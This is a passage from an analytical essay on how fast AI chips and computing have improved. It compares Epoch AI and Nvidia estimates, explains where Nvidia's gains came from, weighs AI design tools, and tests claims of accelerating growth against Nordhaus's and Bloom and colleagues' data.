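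Two groups have published most of the estimates. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Epoch AI tracks 16-bit performance separately, and its sales data show performance per dollar. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) covers energy efficiency. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025.

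| Measure | Analysis | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | Epoch AI, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| | Epoch AI, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years |
| | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Per dollar | Epoch AI, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| | Epoch AI, chips sold since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
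| Per watt | Epoch AI, leading chips | 40% | 2.1 years |
| | Del Sozzo and colleagues, best chip each year, 16-bit | 55% | 1.6 years |

The two 16-bit rates per chip differ mainly because of tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI gives them a separate trend line, so its growth rates exclude the jump in speed when they arrived. Del Sozzo and colleagues use one line and switch to tensor cores as soon as a chip has them, because tensor cores take up space that ordinary circuits could use. They also use 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Their 62% therefore describes the improvement available to buyers of Nvidia's chips, but it includes the effects of a change in number format and a one-time change in design.

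The 16-bit performance of each year's best Nvidia chip grew by 69% a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found was only slightly slower than the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But the Intel figures come from running test programs, while the GPU figures are theoretical maximums. A chip can reach its maximum only if data arrives from memory fast enough, and the memory bandwidth of the same chips grew by just 30% a year. Programs that need a lot of data for each calculation have therefore gained much less than 69% a year.

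Performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance because the chips became more expensive. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar. The 17-fold figure seems to use 8-bit arithmetic for the H100. At 16 bits, the H100 is about 50 times as fast as the P100 for six times the price, so it does eight to nine times as much computation per dollar.

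The 49% rate since 2023 accounts for number formats, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. But it covers only three years and may exaggerate the long-run rate. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. By late 2025, Google's own TPU v6e chip delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google pays only its manufacturing partners for its chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit.

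The recent growth rate of energy efficiency is uncertain. The 2026 overview repeats the 40% growth rate but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or roughly 32% growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found similar growth of 34% a year for whole AI supercomputers, almost all of it from more efficient chips.

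### Why total capacity grows faster

The world's computing capacity for AI has grown much faster than the performance of any one chip. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

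These figures combine the effects of better chips and higher spending, which can be separated using Epoch AI's sales data. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips Epoch covers rose about 2.7-fold, from about $22 billion to $60 billion. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so each contributed about half of the growth. During 2023, almost all the growth came from spending, which quadrupled between the first quarter and the last.

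The largest machines show the same pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that each year the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer rose 1.9-fold and its power needs doubled. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware and needed around 300 megawatts. A nine-month doubling time for capacity therefore doesn't show that chips are improving at that rate.

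### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the improvement in the company's chips in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk at the Hot Chips conference. He compared the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performed 4,000 trillion. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. Each chip is rated in the shortest number format it supported, so the K20X's operations used 32-bit numbers and the B200's 4-bit ones.

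| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Doublings, K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5-fold | 12.5-fold | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| More silicon per chip | | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000-fold | 4,800-fold | 12.2 |

The factors multiply, so the first gain would still have been 16 × 12.5 × 2 = 400-fold without any improvement in manufacturing. Manufacturing supplied only 1.3 of the 10 doublings between the K20X and the H100. On its own, it would have made chips about 10% faster each year, doubling their speed every seven and a half years.

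This probably understates manufacturing's contribution. By Nvidia's count, the K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 had 80 billion, 11 times as many. The specialised circuits use many of these transistors, so the gains from design depended partly on manufacturing, as they had in the processors of the 1990s.

Specialised instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic each time the chip reads an instruction. In Dally's estimates, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5, so a chip that does one such calculation per instruction spends 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. A tensor core instead multiplies whole blocks of numbers. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications, in one clock cycle.

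With tensor cores, the preparation uses only 22% as much energy as the arithmetic, or 16% in the 8-bit version. Engineers have therefore captured most of the gain from reducing this overhead. Eliminating what remains in the 8-bit version would save only about 14% of the combined energy.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips have supported it since 2020, but only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Developers can sometimes set half of a model's numbers to zero without making the model much worse, and the calculation then runs up to twice as fast.

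The last factor in the table comes from using more silicon. The H100 was already close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece, so for the B200 Nvidia joined two such pieces, called dies, into a single processor. Doubling the silicon adds speed without making either die better. Higher power use also contributed about a factor of four to the 5,000-fold gain, since Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold.

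### Why shorter formats run out

Shorter numbers take up less memory, move around the chip faster, and need much smaller circuits to multiply them. Long multiplication multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so halving the number of digits in both cuts the work to a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 reduces it 16-fold, which matches Dally's first factor. But on a chip that supports several formats, halving the length usually only doubles the speed, as it did when Nvidia went from 8 bits to 4.

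AI models tolerate short numbers because their results depend on millions of small contributions, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Engineers also made very short formats workable, for example by giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that 16 possible values can cover the range the group needs. On an Nvidia test chip that Dally describes, the scaling added only 0.8% to the energy used.

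But even if AI models could work with single bits, 4-bit numbers could be halved in length only twice more. That would bring about a fourfold gain if each halving doubled the speed, compared with the five doublings that shorter formats supplied between 2012 and 2024. Epoch AI concludes that chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. The unneeded bits were a limited supply, like the empty space that Moore's "cleverness" had filled by 1975, and engineers used them up at a fairly steady pace.

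Dally still expects progress. In 2024 he estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could together make chips about ten times as efficient. That is a little over three doublings, compared with about ten in the 1,250-fold improvement of the previous 12 years.

### Growth at a fixed number format

The pace of Huang's law, a version of Moore's law that admirers named after Nvidia's chief executive, depends heavily on the number format used to measure it. At a 2024 trade show, Nvidia compared 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 of 2016 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200, using sparsity. That is a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year by Del Sozzo and colleagues' calculation. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the B200 performs about 2,200 trillion operations per second, a gain of about 115-fold, or 81% a year.

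Even that rate depends on where the comparison starts. The table compares Nvidia's leading chips at 16-bit precision without sparsity, using speeds and release dates from Epoch AI's list.

| Chip | Release | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Gain over previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 21 | |
| V100 | June 2017 | 120 | 5.7-fold |
| A100 | May 2020 | 310 | 2.6-fold |
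| H100 | September 2022 | 990 | 3.2-fold |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2,200 | 2.2-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 2,500 | 1.1-fold |

The largest jump came in 2017, when the V100 introduced tensor cores. From the V100 to the Blackwell Ultra, performance grew 21-fold in about eight years, or 45% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. The last two chips have two dies each. Performance per die grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 16-bit performance across many manufacturers.

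At a fixed number format, AI chips have improved several times as fast as ordinary processors did after 2011, but somewhat more slowly than the fastest single processors of 1986–2003. Most of the growth per die came before 2023. Each Blackwell Ultra die is only about 26% faster than the H100 was three years earlier, a gain of 8% a year. Manufacturing improved little over those years (Dally's factor for it rose only from 2.5 to 3), and neither chip's dies could be made much larger.

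Designers may have put their effort into improvements other than 16-bit speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, on a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only 16-bit operations would miss much of that progress. The table also leaves out Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which Epoch AI says had recently begun shipping as of autumn 2026.

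Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor cores, improved even more slowly. On this measure, the B200 is only 16 times as fast as the K20X, a gain of 28% a year. This is partly because chip designers chose to use the space for other things. The clearest example is 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. Its performance on Nvidia's best chips grew by 41% a year, but has fallen since the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that by 2025, AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Some of the rapid growth in AI performance therefore came from design choices that slowed or reversed progress for other users.

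### AI as a design tool

Faster AI chips could also speed up progress by improving the software engineers use to design the next ones. This feedback loop would be more direct than any that earlier design tools created, because the chips would be both the product and the main input.

The best-known attempt to use AI in chip design is a method for arranging a chip's large blocks, which Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021). A neural network places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on the length and crowding of the wiring. With practice on many layouts, it learns which placements score well. The Google team reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in power, speed and area. The same job can take people months. Google has used the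 method on its own AI processors, called TPUs.

Other researchers questioned whether the method was better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested a public version in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that it usually did worse than a commercial layout program and simulated annealing, the technique behind the TimberWolf program that Intel used in the 1980s. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had skipped the training on earlier layouts and used far less computing power than Google did. Both objections matter because the method is supposed to improve with experience. But the comparison with human engineers can't settle the dispute, because good conventional software might have saved the same months.

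Google's processors provide a rough check on whether the method changed the pace. In Epoch AI's list, 16-bit performance rose from 45 trillion operations per second on the TPU v2 of 2017 to 280 trillion on the v4 of 2021, a gain of 57% a year. It then reached 920 trillion on the v6e of 2024, a gain of 49% a year. Google rates its 2025 chip, Ironwood, at about 2,300 trillion, which would raise the later rate to roughly 70%. But Ironwood has two computing dies, and the rate per die is about 44%. Growth therefore sped up only if the second die counts as a design improvement. With so few chips, the comparison could also miss a modest benefit.

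In 2025 Google DeepMind applied a more general system, AlphaEvolve, to a TPU circuit. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Removing them reduced the circuit's area and power use, and Google planned to include the change in a coming TPU. The paper doesn't give the size of the saving, and it notes that ordinary synthesis software had found the same improvement later in the design process, so AlphaEvolve made the correction earlier but didn't improve the finished chip.

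Many more companies use commercial optimisers, such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus. A layout program has many settings, which engineers traditionally adjust by trial and error. The optimisers run the program repeatedly and learn which settings work. In 2023 Synopsys announced that customers had completed 100 commercial designs with DSO.ai, and that some had cut power use by up to 25% or tripled engineers' productivity. These are the seller's best cases, and the results depend on how well engineers had already tuned their designs.

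Even in the best case, a 25% cut in power would give a third more computation per watt, equal to only about ten months of progress at 40% a year. To raise the growth rate, the optimiser would have to produce a similar new saving in every generation.

The timing also counts against AI design tools as the cause of the rapid growth so far. Nvidia introduced tensor cores four years before Google published its placement method, and most of the move to shorter number formats was under way by then. People were still doing most of the work of finding such design ideas. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt credits much of the gain to Dally's research group of more than 300 people.

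## A century of computing: claims that growth was faster than exponential

Some writers argue that computing has improved faster than exponentially for a century or more, because its doubling time has kept shrinking. If they are right, the changes of pace, including the slowdowns after 1975 and 2004, were temporary departures from this trend, and faster computers may have been speeding up the design of their successors all along. The long-run data do show one enormous acceleration, in the 1940s, but the evidence for a continuing one is much weaker.

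### How a doubling time can shrink

Suppose the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 10 years, 9 years, 8.1 years and so on. Their total never exceeds 100 years, however many we add, so the curve would reach infinity within a century. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and its end point a finite-time singularity. No machine can be infinitely fast, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down eventually.

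Double exponential growth is milder. The growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, so the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

If the points on a chart are widely scattered, both kinds of growth can look much like a single jump in the growth rate.

### The break of the 1940s

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. His unit of computing power is a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition speed until about 1944, then formulas that also count memory, and finally benchmarks such as SPEC. His costs include both buying and running the machine.

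Errors could build up across the many links in the series. To check, Nordhaus had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times as fast by the linked series.

The table converts his estimates for each decade, which he gives as logarithmic rates, into ordinary yearly falls in the inflation-adjusted cost of computing.

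| Period | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The rate before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. When Nordhaus compared typical machines instead, he found gains of around 3% a year, about as fast as the whole economy. Mechanical calculators had brought so little progress that in a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120.

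Data from this period are poor. Nordhaus had reliable prices and speeds for only 12 devices from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. But a factor of three is less than three years of growth at the pace of the late 1940s, so better data probably wouldn't remove the break. A statistical test placed the break in 1944 but couldn't rule out the years on either side.

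After the break, progress slowed in each of the next three decades, sped up sharply around 1985 and then slowed a little. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically convincing. If we divide the record only once, at 1980, we still find an acceleration, with the halving time falling from 22 months to 13, but this hides the long slowdown between 1945 and 1985.

Nordhaus could not explain that slowdown. The 1985 acceleration coincides with the faster growth in processor speed described earlier, and possibly also with a change in his sample. The typical machine in his data had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, presumably because the sample had come to include small personal computers as well as mainframes.

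Nordhaus credits the break of the 1940s, the largest acceleration of all, to inventions such as relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs. Design software can't have caused it, because there were no computers to run it on. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing fell more than 200,000-fold from 1945 to 1975. Engineers could use far more computing power in 1975 than in 1945, yet the pace of improvement had dropped.

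### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of faster-than-exponential growth. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that each generation of a technology helps people build the next, so the growth rate keeps rising. One of his examples, in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), is the feedback loop between computers and the tools used to design them. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used workstations that worked out many of the details.

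Kurzweil's 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the end of the century. The three-year figure depends heavily on where the period ends. It implies roughly 10,000-fold growth over 40 years, but that includes the sudden gain from the first electronic computers, which appeared before 1950. The average spreads that gain over decades in which Nordhaus found little improvement.

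Kurzweil also uses figures that ordinary exponential growth would explain. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he says that it took 90 years to get the first MIPS (a million instructions per second) for $1,000, and that the industry was now adding another every day. But exponential growth at a constant rate also adds more each year than the year before. A computer that Kurzweil bought a few years later provided about 500 MIPS per $1,000. If that figure doubled every year, it would rise by 500 in the next year, or more than one a day.

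Kurzweil's broadest claim, in Edge's *The Singularity*, is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings would make the progress of the 21st century about a thousand times as great as that of the 20th. But progress in general has no unit, so nobody can measure it to test the claim, as Nordhaus did with the cost of computing.

### Fitting curves to record-breaking machines

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested for acceleration more rigorously in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They studied the storage, transmission and processing of information, measuring each by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six resulting series go back to the nineteenth century. They included only machines that outperformed all earlier ones.

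They then fitted this curve to each series:

performance = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

Here *t* is time, *α* and *β* set the starting level and pace, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If *λ* is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |*λ*| years every year. With a *λ* of −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about eight months each decade.

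In all six series, *λ* was negative and statistically significant, so the constant doubling time associated with Moore's law does not describe the whole period. But Nagy and colleagues could not tell which kind of acceleration described it best. They compared the hyperbola with a double exponential and with two straight lines joined at the best-fitting date, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The two lines scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

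The series for processing speed begins with mechanical calculators and ends with integrated circuits, so one jump in the 1940s could make growth seem to accelerate across the whole series. The other series don't depend on that jump, but they include other changes in technology. Storage went from punched cards to magnetic tape and then to disks, and transmission went from single cables to optical ones. To show that growth kept accelerating, researchers would also have to find acceleration within the electronic era, where Nordhaus's growth rates rise and fall.

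Nagy and colleagues had good reason to distrust models with separate phases. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments," and add that nothing in a model with two trends rules out a third. Their own method makes a slowdown at the end of a series easy to miss until the next record arrives, because a year without a record adds no point to the chart.

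### The exchange between Tuomi and Kurzweil

In 2002 Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid, so it wasn't about to end. He used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant rate. By that standard, the fits to Intel's transistor counts described earlier count against the law. He found similar irregularities in processor speeds and prices. The speed ratings of Intel's processors stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. Quality-adjusted processor prices fell by an average of 35% a year in 1985–1996, but by 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995.

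Tuomi also objected to the idea behind the curve, Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which progress depends mostly on earlier progress. A quantity that grows exponentially, like money in a savings account, grows at a rate that depends only on its own size. Tuomi argued that the chip industry had instead repeatedly run out of customers and needed new markets, including calculators, the IBM personal computer and the internet. He thought progress depended on inventions outside the industry that nobody could have predicted.

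A 2014 post by MIRI, a research institute, *Exponential and Non-Exponential Trends in Information Technology*, quotes Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, two of his own computers "never really existed". One was a quarter-MIPS machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the other was a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)". In August 2003, Emerson's *Technological Acceleration* announced that the two would also debate in person at a Stanford conference.

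As MIRI points out, Tuomi never said that growth was linear. Kurzweil's two computers show that it was very fast. If the first cost $3 million to $5 million, computing per dollar grew 6 million to 10 million-fold between 1967 and about 2003, or one doubling every 19 months before adjusting for inflation. But two points give only an average, so the doubling time could have been constant, shrinking or irregular in between.

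Tuomi's main claim holds, because neither chips nor computers improved at a constant rate. His claim that prices never halved every 18 months is weaker, because it rests on the conversion error described earlier. By Berndt and colleagues' estimate, desktop computer prices halved every 16 months in 1994–1999, not every 24, as Tuomi wrote. Processor prices fell by an average of 35% a year, which means they halved every 19 months, close to the popular figure of 18.

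Some of Tuomi's evidence even supports Kurzweil's claim that progress accelerated. In Berndt and colleagues' estimates, desktop computer prices fell faster in each period than in the one before. But memory prices fell much more slowly from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s than in the late 1970s. If one feedback loop were driving the whole industry, both declines should have sped up.

### How slowing technologies can form a smooth curve

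Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies slow down. To him, Moore's law is one of several methods that have kept computing growing. Jurvetson explains in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that each technology follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, then rapid, and then levels off as engineers approach the technology's limits. By then, another technology has usually overtaken it.

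Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and eventually performs 100 times as well as the last one. The best available machine then doubles in performance every 18 months on average, because 100-fold growth is 6.6 doublings. Within each decade it improves quickly and then stalls. But on a chart that covers a century and many factors of ten, the stalls are barely visible, and a line along the top of the points looks almost straight. New technologies often start worse than the ones they will replace, but the line leaves them out until they take the lead.

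The line bends upward if successors arrive more often or bring larger gains, and it flattens if none arrives. Its past smoothness doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, by the physicist Theodore Modis, argues that the whole trend is one large S-curve. When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its final height, it is only 10% below the matching exponential, so by the time anyone notices the bend, only about tenfold growth remains. This is true of a simple S-curve, but it doesn't show that computing as a whole follows one.

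The dates of past transitions don't support the idea that new computing technologies arrived at steadily shorter intervals. In Nordhaus's data, electromechanical devices first appear in 1902, relays in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. The gaps are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years. Nothing has replaced the microprocessor in the 55 years since, unless we count graphics chips, which also consist of transistors on silicon. Nordhaus noted that the gains in the three decades before his study all came from improving the same basic technology.

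Jurvetson also writes that the Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully affect the long-term trend. But the largest break that Nordhaus finds falls in the middle of a world war, which suggests that the trend looks smooth partly because of how the chart is drawn.

### Evidence for separate phases

Energy efficiency once looked like one of the steadiest trends in computing. The researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, credits it with making laptops and other mobile devices possible. In 2011 he and three colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since 1946. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two and a half years after 2000, around when engineers ran out of room to lower the voltage. The 2011 analysis covered most of a decade of this slower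 growth, but those years barely affected its trend line because it was fitted to more than 60 years of data.

DRAM has also improved in distinct phases. Its capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, but Hennessy and Patterson, quoted by MIRI, report that it doubled only every two years from 1998 and only once from 2006 to 2010. MIRI found a similar slowdown in the growth of memory per dollar. Hard drive prices followed a steady trend until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed factories and prices rose.

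Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law Revisited through Intel Chip Density*, argue that even transistor density grew in waves. They fitted a series of S-curves to the density of Intel's chips and found six waves between 1959 and 2013. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The average pace is believable, since tenfold growth every nine years is a doubling every 2.7 years, close to the rate at which finer lines raised density over much of the period. Regular pauses of three years or more are less believable, because Intel introduced a new manufacturing generation about every two years from the 1990s until 2014. Some of the waves may reflect the dates of new processor designs, and a model with enough S-curves can fit almost any rising series.

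Changing the measure can also make the phases disappear. Sun, Narayana and colleagues (2016) show in *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* that Moore's law, Koomey's trend and another popular index all drift from their original growth rates. The paper proposes an index that divides a computer's speed by its delay, energy use, volume and a measure of cost. This index doubled every year from 1946 to 2016, even as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

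This result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the index's cost factor comes from a straight-line trend in the logarithm of price and so grows smoothly by construction. Multiplying several quantities can also hide a slowdown in one behind rapid gains in another. And a constant doubling time after 1946 is evidence against Kurzweil's claim, since it means growth did not accelerate during the electronic era.

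### Did the long-run curves predict what followed?

In 2007 Nordhaus saw "no slackening of innovation" in computing. The table compares the long-run trends with the growth rates that earlier sections report for later years.

| Trend | Doubling time when published | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computing per dollar | 14 months (1995–2006) | Over 6 years for Intel processors (2009–2019), 21–30 months for AI chips |
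| Kurzweil, computing per dollar | 12 months and shrinking | The same |
| Koomey, computing per unit of energy | 19 months (1946–2009) | 19–28 months for AI chips and supercomputers |

None of the doubling times has become shorter. At the last rate Nordhaus reported, the average PassMark score of Intel processors at a similar price would have risen almost 700-fold between early 2009 and late 2019, but it only about tripled. The comparison isn't exact, because he priced whole computers and adjusted for inflation, but neither difference could explain a gap of that size.

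AI chips came closer to the earlier trends. At Nordhaus's rate, computation per dollar would have risen about 50-fold between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its H100 of 2022, three to six times the actual gain. The chips came closest to Koomey's trend in energy efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of Nvidia's best chips improved at the rate Koomey found, although Epoch AI's estimates are lower.

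MIRI's 2014 conclusion was more favourable. It found that inflation-adjusted MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially, though MIPS ratings count extra cores in full even if most programs can't use them. MIRI also found that Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of clock speeds was badly wrong. He had relied on the industry's 2002 roadmap, in which speeds kept rising until 2016.

Nagy and colleagues were more cautious than Kurzweil. They warned that their curves described the past and might not predict the future, and that hyperbolic growth would have to break down. They expected a model with separate trends to predict poorly because new trends could always appear. That is roughly what happened, and as a result their smooth curves predicted poorly too.

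Since then, the peak speed of Nvidia's best AI chips has come closest to Kurzweil's curve. It doubled about once a year between 2012 and 2024, partly because the chips switched to shorter number formats.

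## Steady growth with rising research effort: what the curve can and cannot show about tools

Most of the trends described so far show how fast chips improved, but not how much work this took. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years on average, while the chip industry's research effort rose roughly 18-fold. If researchers had stayed as effective as they were in 1971, growth should have become much faster. The growth curve would look the same whether design tools helped little or helped a lot while the problems became harder even faster.

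### How economists counted the effort

The 18-fold figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips it uses a growth rate of 35% a year, which is the continuous rate for doubling every two years (ln 2 / 2) and is equivalent to 41% compounded yearly. This rate applies to the number of transistors per processor, which the paper calls density.

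To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the companies could have hired with that money. Effort grew by about 6.7% a year, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years. They kept the 18-fold figure in the paper they published in 2020.

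The result depends on which research is counted. Companies such as IBM and Samsung make many other products, so the economists estimated how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors from the share of its patents that did. They make this adjustment only for conglomerates in their baseline measure, but for every company in a narrow one. The last column of the table gives *β*, a measure of difficulty explained below.

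| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied *β* |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 8-fold | 0.14 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.19 |
| Broad, with half weight for conglomerates and memory specialists | 26-fold | 0.22 |
| Intel alone, narrow measure | 347-fold | 0.39 |

The narrow measure probably leaves out much of the work on design. Semiconductor patents made up 75% of Intel's total in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, presumably because patents on processor design belong to other categories. The figure for Intel alone is misleading because Intel was a young company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the increase mostly reflects the company's own growth. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), put the rise for the whole industry at 25-fold since 1970.

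### Objections to the measure

Bloom and colleagues assumed that growth was constant instead of measuring it. The transistor counts given earlier for Intel's processors grew at a continuous rate of about 37% a year from 1971 to 1982 and 29% from 1982 to 1993. Such changes are small next to an 18-fold rise in research effort, so they hardly affect the main result. But a series that assumes constant growth can't show whether growth changed when engineers adopted a new design tool.

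A more basic objection is that exponential growth is a strange standard for judging researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anyone should be surprised that doubling an enormous number of transistors takes more people than doubling a small one. Transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each unit of research effort added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year in 2014 as in 1971. The economists partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their standard is still the right one for the question of feedback, because acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate.

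Their measure of effort also mixes people with tools. Research budgets pay for computers and software as well as salaries, but the calculation converts all of this spending into an equivalent number of graduates. A dollar spent on computing bought far more in 2014 than in 1971, and this gain appears as higher productivity instead of greater effort. Free tools also raise measured productivity. Intel used circuit simulation, layout and synthesis programs from Berkeley, and the measured spending doesn't seem to include university research. Productivity fell despite this help, which makes the decline more striking, but the figures can't show how much the tools helped.

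Some of the added research may also have achieved little, because companies can duplicate one another's work or do research mainly to protect their market position. When Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.7 times as many ideas, the estimated decline in research productivity was 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

### Factory costs and the effort test

Research budgets leave out the cost of building factories, which was rising even faster. In his 1995 retrospective, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore recalled that a typical piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel began in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The newer machines handled about as many wafers per hour, but each wafer had 16 times the area. At that price, equipment would cost about 60 times as much for the same area of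 silicon processed per hour, before adjusting for inflation.

Factories under construction cost more than $2 billion, and Moore expected work on the first $3 billion one to begin by 1998. He warned that "capital costs are rising far faster than revenue in the industry". Chipmakers had made up for rising costs by improving yields and keeping machines busy, but they had little room left to do more of either. They couldn't rely on sales growth for long, because if the industry kept growing at the same rate, it would make up 10% of the world economy by about 2025. He concluded that money would come to control the rate of progress.

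Moore was wrong in the short run, because the industry was then moving from three-year to two-year chip generations. His warning better fits the period after 2012, when companies began to skip generations or stop competing.

The table compares effort across the main changes of pace.

| Change of pace | Evidence on effort |
|---|---|
| Processor speed, 1986–2003: growth rose from 25–35% to 52% a year | A few graduate students at first, later design teams of 500 |
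| Chip generations, 1990s: from three years to two | Intel's research budget rose by about a third in one year |
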